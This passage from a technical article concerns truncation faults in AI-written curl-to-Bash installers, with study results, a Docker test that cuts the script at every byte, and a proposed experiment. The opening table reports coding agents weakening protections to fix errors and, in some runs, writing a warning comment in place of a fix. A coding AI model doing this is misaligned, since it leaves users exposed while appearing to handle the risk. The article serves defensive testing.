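| Weakened a protection to fix an error | 27 | 48.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
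| Protected one part of the code but not another | 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Left a temporary measure unfinished | 21 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Relied on the user to complete a security step | 12 | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Followed an insecure instruction | 12 | 8.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

Both changes helped in the first row, which is the most relevant to a wrapper. "Ready for production" is therefore worth adding to an installer request, although nobody has tested whether it produces wrappers.

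Faults caused by an insecure instruction rose from one run in 12 to three with the production request, five with the request for well-structured code, and four with the stronger model. These numbers are too small to show a reliable increase, but they suggest that a broad request for quality may not override a specific bad instruction, such as "keep every command at the top level".

Three identical runs produced both secure and insecure results for 123 (22.0%) of the 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a configuration. One safe installer is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be safe, and a developer who has the model rewrite the script needs to test it again.

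In 90 of the 434 runs where the fault returned, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk, often writing a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a fix. An installer might similarly have a comment such as "download this file completely before running it" above unprotected commands, but someone who pipes the script into Bash won't see it.

### Asking for a separate review

A model can review a script in a new session, where it doesn't see the conversation that produced the script. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms, compared with 27.1% for a first review in the original session and 21.7% for a second. A new session therefore isn't clearly better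 than asking once in the original session.

Both kinds of first review found only about a fifth of the errors that consisted of something missing. An open-ended review could therefore easily overlook a missing wrapper, so the request should name truncation. OpenSSF suggests asking about one kind of fault and requiring specific evidence. For an installer, that could be:

```
Users pipe this script into Bash. What happens if the download
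stops partway? Find the earliest cut that would leave the machine
changed but the installation unfinished, and quote the last line
that would run. If no cut can do this, explain what prevents it.
```

A leading question like this can cause false alarms. The quoted line makes the answer easy to check, and the last sentence lets the model say the script is sound.

A different model may find different errors. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer.

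### Cutting the script off at every byte

The truncation test runs every possible beginning of the installer in a disposable container, an isolated environment with its own files:

1. Build a container image with everything the installer expects to find, including an older version of the program if the script performs upgrades.
2. Run the complete installer in a new container and record the resulting files and exit status.
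3. For each length *n*, from zero to one byte less than the full size, start another new container without network access and feed the first *n* bytes to the shell.
4. Record the exit status and compare the files with those in the original image.
5. Pass that length if the files match either the original image or the result of the complete installation. Any other result is a failure.

With Docker, this loop does steps 3 and 4:

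```
size=$(wc -c < install.sh)
for ((n = 0; n < size; n++)); do
  head -c "$n" install.sh |
    docker run -i --name cut --network none test-image timeout 10 bash
  echo "length $n, status $?"
  docker diff cut
  docker rm cut > /dev/null
done
```

`head -c` outputs the first *n* bytes, `timeout` stops a script that hangs, and `docker diff` lists the files the script added, changed or deleted. The container should have no access to the developer's directories, since a shortened `rm` command may delete everything it can reach.

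Blocking the network makes the test safer but can hide faults. If an installer uses `set -e` and its first download fails, the shell exits before it runs the later lines, so the test can't detect the harm they might do when the script is cut short. The image therefore needs a stand-in program called `curl` that supplies a prepared file. Step 2 shows whether this works. If the complete installer can't install anything in the container, harmless results from the shorter runs aren't evidence that the script is safe.

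Step 5 accepts a completed installation because some cuts near the end are harmless, such as one that removes only the final newline. If the installer accepts options, the test should use some, as in `bash -s -- --version 1.4`, because a cut partway through the last line can make a function wrapper run without them. `docker diff` lists the names of changed files but not their contents, so the developer also has to compare the installed files' hashes to detect whether the wrong version was installed.

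The exit status needs a separate check, because a script that is cut off partway can leave the machine unchanged and still exit with a status that an automated build treats as success.

The five-line upgrade script from earlier is 142 bytes long, so there are 142 lengths to test. If root runs the script, 13 lengths leave the files unchanged, one completes the upgrade, and 128 leave the machine in some other state. The shortest length that fails is seven bytes, where `mkdir -` creates a directory named `-`. With the brace wrapper, every length passes.

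### The cost, and a cheaper choice of cuts

A 4,000-byte installer needs 4,000 runs, which take about 33 minutes at half a second each. Running eight containers at once reduces this to about four minutes.

Cutting only at the ends of lines would be faster, but it would miss a line that stops at `rm -rf /opt`. A better shortcut is to check each beginning with `bash -n` and skip the container if it finds a syntax error. The developer can add this as the first line inside the loop:

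```
head -c "$n" install.sh | bash -n 2>/dev/null || continue
```

This works because when a truncated script ends in an unfinished command, the shell runs only the complete commands before it. The test already covers the shorter version that ends right after those commands, which makes the same changes. The full test is needed if a program such as `cat` reads part of the script as input.

If a 4,000-byte script has `#!/bin/sh` on the first line and braces around everything else, only 12 truncated copies pass the syntax check. Eleven end before the opening brace, and one lacks only the final newline. Running these 12 in containers takes about six seconds in total, and each syntax check adds a few milliseconds. Without the braces, many more copies pass and need to be run, but the developer can stop at the first failure.

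If the model has to fix a failure, the developer can give it the cut-off text and the list of changed files, then repeat the whole test on the new version. The complete installer also needs another run. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues, 2026) found that stricter security prompts sometimes made older models silently remove things the task had asked for.

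Some projects already have most of what this test needs. Aspire, a Microsoft tool for building applications, has tests that run its installers through real pipes with a temporary home directory. The tests in *PipedInstallTests.cs* cover help messages, invalid options and arguments that contain spaces. They always send the complete script, but adding shortened copies would be a small change.

`docker diff` doesn't show that a script stopped a service, and a Linux container can't reproduce an installation on macOS. Passing the test also doesn't show that the installer can recover from a full disk or an interrupted run.

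### What static rules catch and miss

A static rule searches code for a pattern without running it. The scanner poutine, which checks automated build pipelines, has one for remote code that a build runs without checking. BoostSecurity's *Unverified Script Execution* lists `curl | bash`, `bash <(curl ...)`, a downloaded program that the build makes executable, and similar commands in PowerShell and Deno. The rule is broader than Monperrus's hook, which matches only pipes.

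The rule checks the command that fetches an installer, not the installer itself. It treats Tailscale's wrapped script the same as an unwrapped one, so it can't show whether a model included the safeguard.

Some of the suggested remedies also leave truncation possible. BoostSecurity recommends downloading from a fixed commit so that the script can't change, but its example still pipes the script into Bash. Curl's `--fail` doesn't help if the download breaks off partway, but checking the script's checksum does.

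ShellCheck doesn't check for a wrapper, but a project could add its own rule that allows only settings, function definitions and one final call at the top level. This would catch most omissions in milliseconds, but it would reject some safe designs and could accept a "setting" that runs a harmful command. The truncation test avoids both problems because it checks the result.

### A proposed experiment

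The same test could measure how often models leave the wrapper out. The design below varies whether the model writes or reviews an installer, and whether the request states how users will run it:

| Task | Delivery not stated | Delivery stated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | "Write an installer for this program." | The same request, plus "Users will pipe it from curl into Bash." |
| Review | "Review this installer. Does it contain any bugs?" | The same request, plus the same sentence |

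None of the four requests mentions truncation or security. The extra sentence also makes a request longer, and length alone might affect the answer. Andročec suggests a placebo of equal length to control for this, so the requests in the left column could include a neutral sentence, such as "Users will run it on several versions of Linux."

All four cells would use the same 100 small programs, with one sample per program in each cell. Using many programs matters because the choice of task can affect the result more than the choice of model. Every sample would start in a new session with an empty project, so the model couldn't copy existing scripts.

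For the writing cells, the researcher would run the truncation test and count the installers that pass at every length. The complete script would also have to work, since an installer that does nothing would otherwise pass. Ong and Vikati (2026) likewise tested generated applications with scripts with fixed pass conditions, not a model as a judge.

For the review cells, the researcher would prepare an unwrapped installer for each program. An answer would count only if it said that the shell might run part of the script after an incomplete download. Two people could score the answers without knowing which request produced each one. To measure false alarms, the researcher would run another 100 reviews per cell on wrapped copies of the same installers.

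With 100 independent samples and an observed rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.098

The margin for the difference between two independent cells with pass rates near 50% is wider, at about 14 points. Halving either margin would take four times as many samples. If no installer in a cell passed, the true pass rate could still be as high as about 3%.

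Comparing the installers written with and without the delivery information would test whether its absence explains the missing safeguards. To measure the generation-review gap, the researcher would count the programs for which a model identified the danger in review but wrote an unsafe installer when given the same delivery information.

If a model rarely identified the danger even when told how the script would be delivered, the researcher could ask it directly what Bash does when a piped script stops halfway. A correct answer would show that the model could state the rule but had not applied it in the review.
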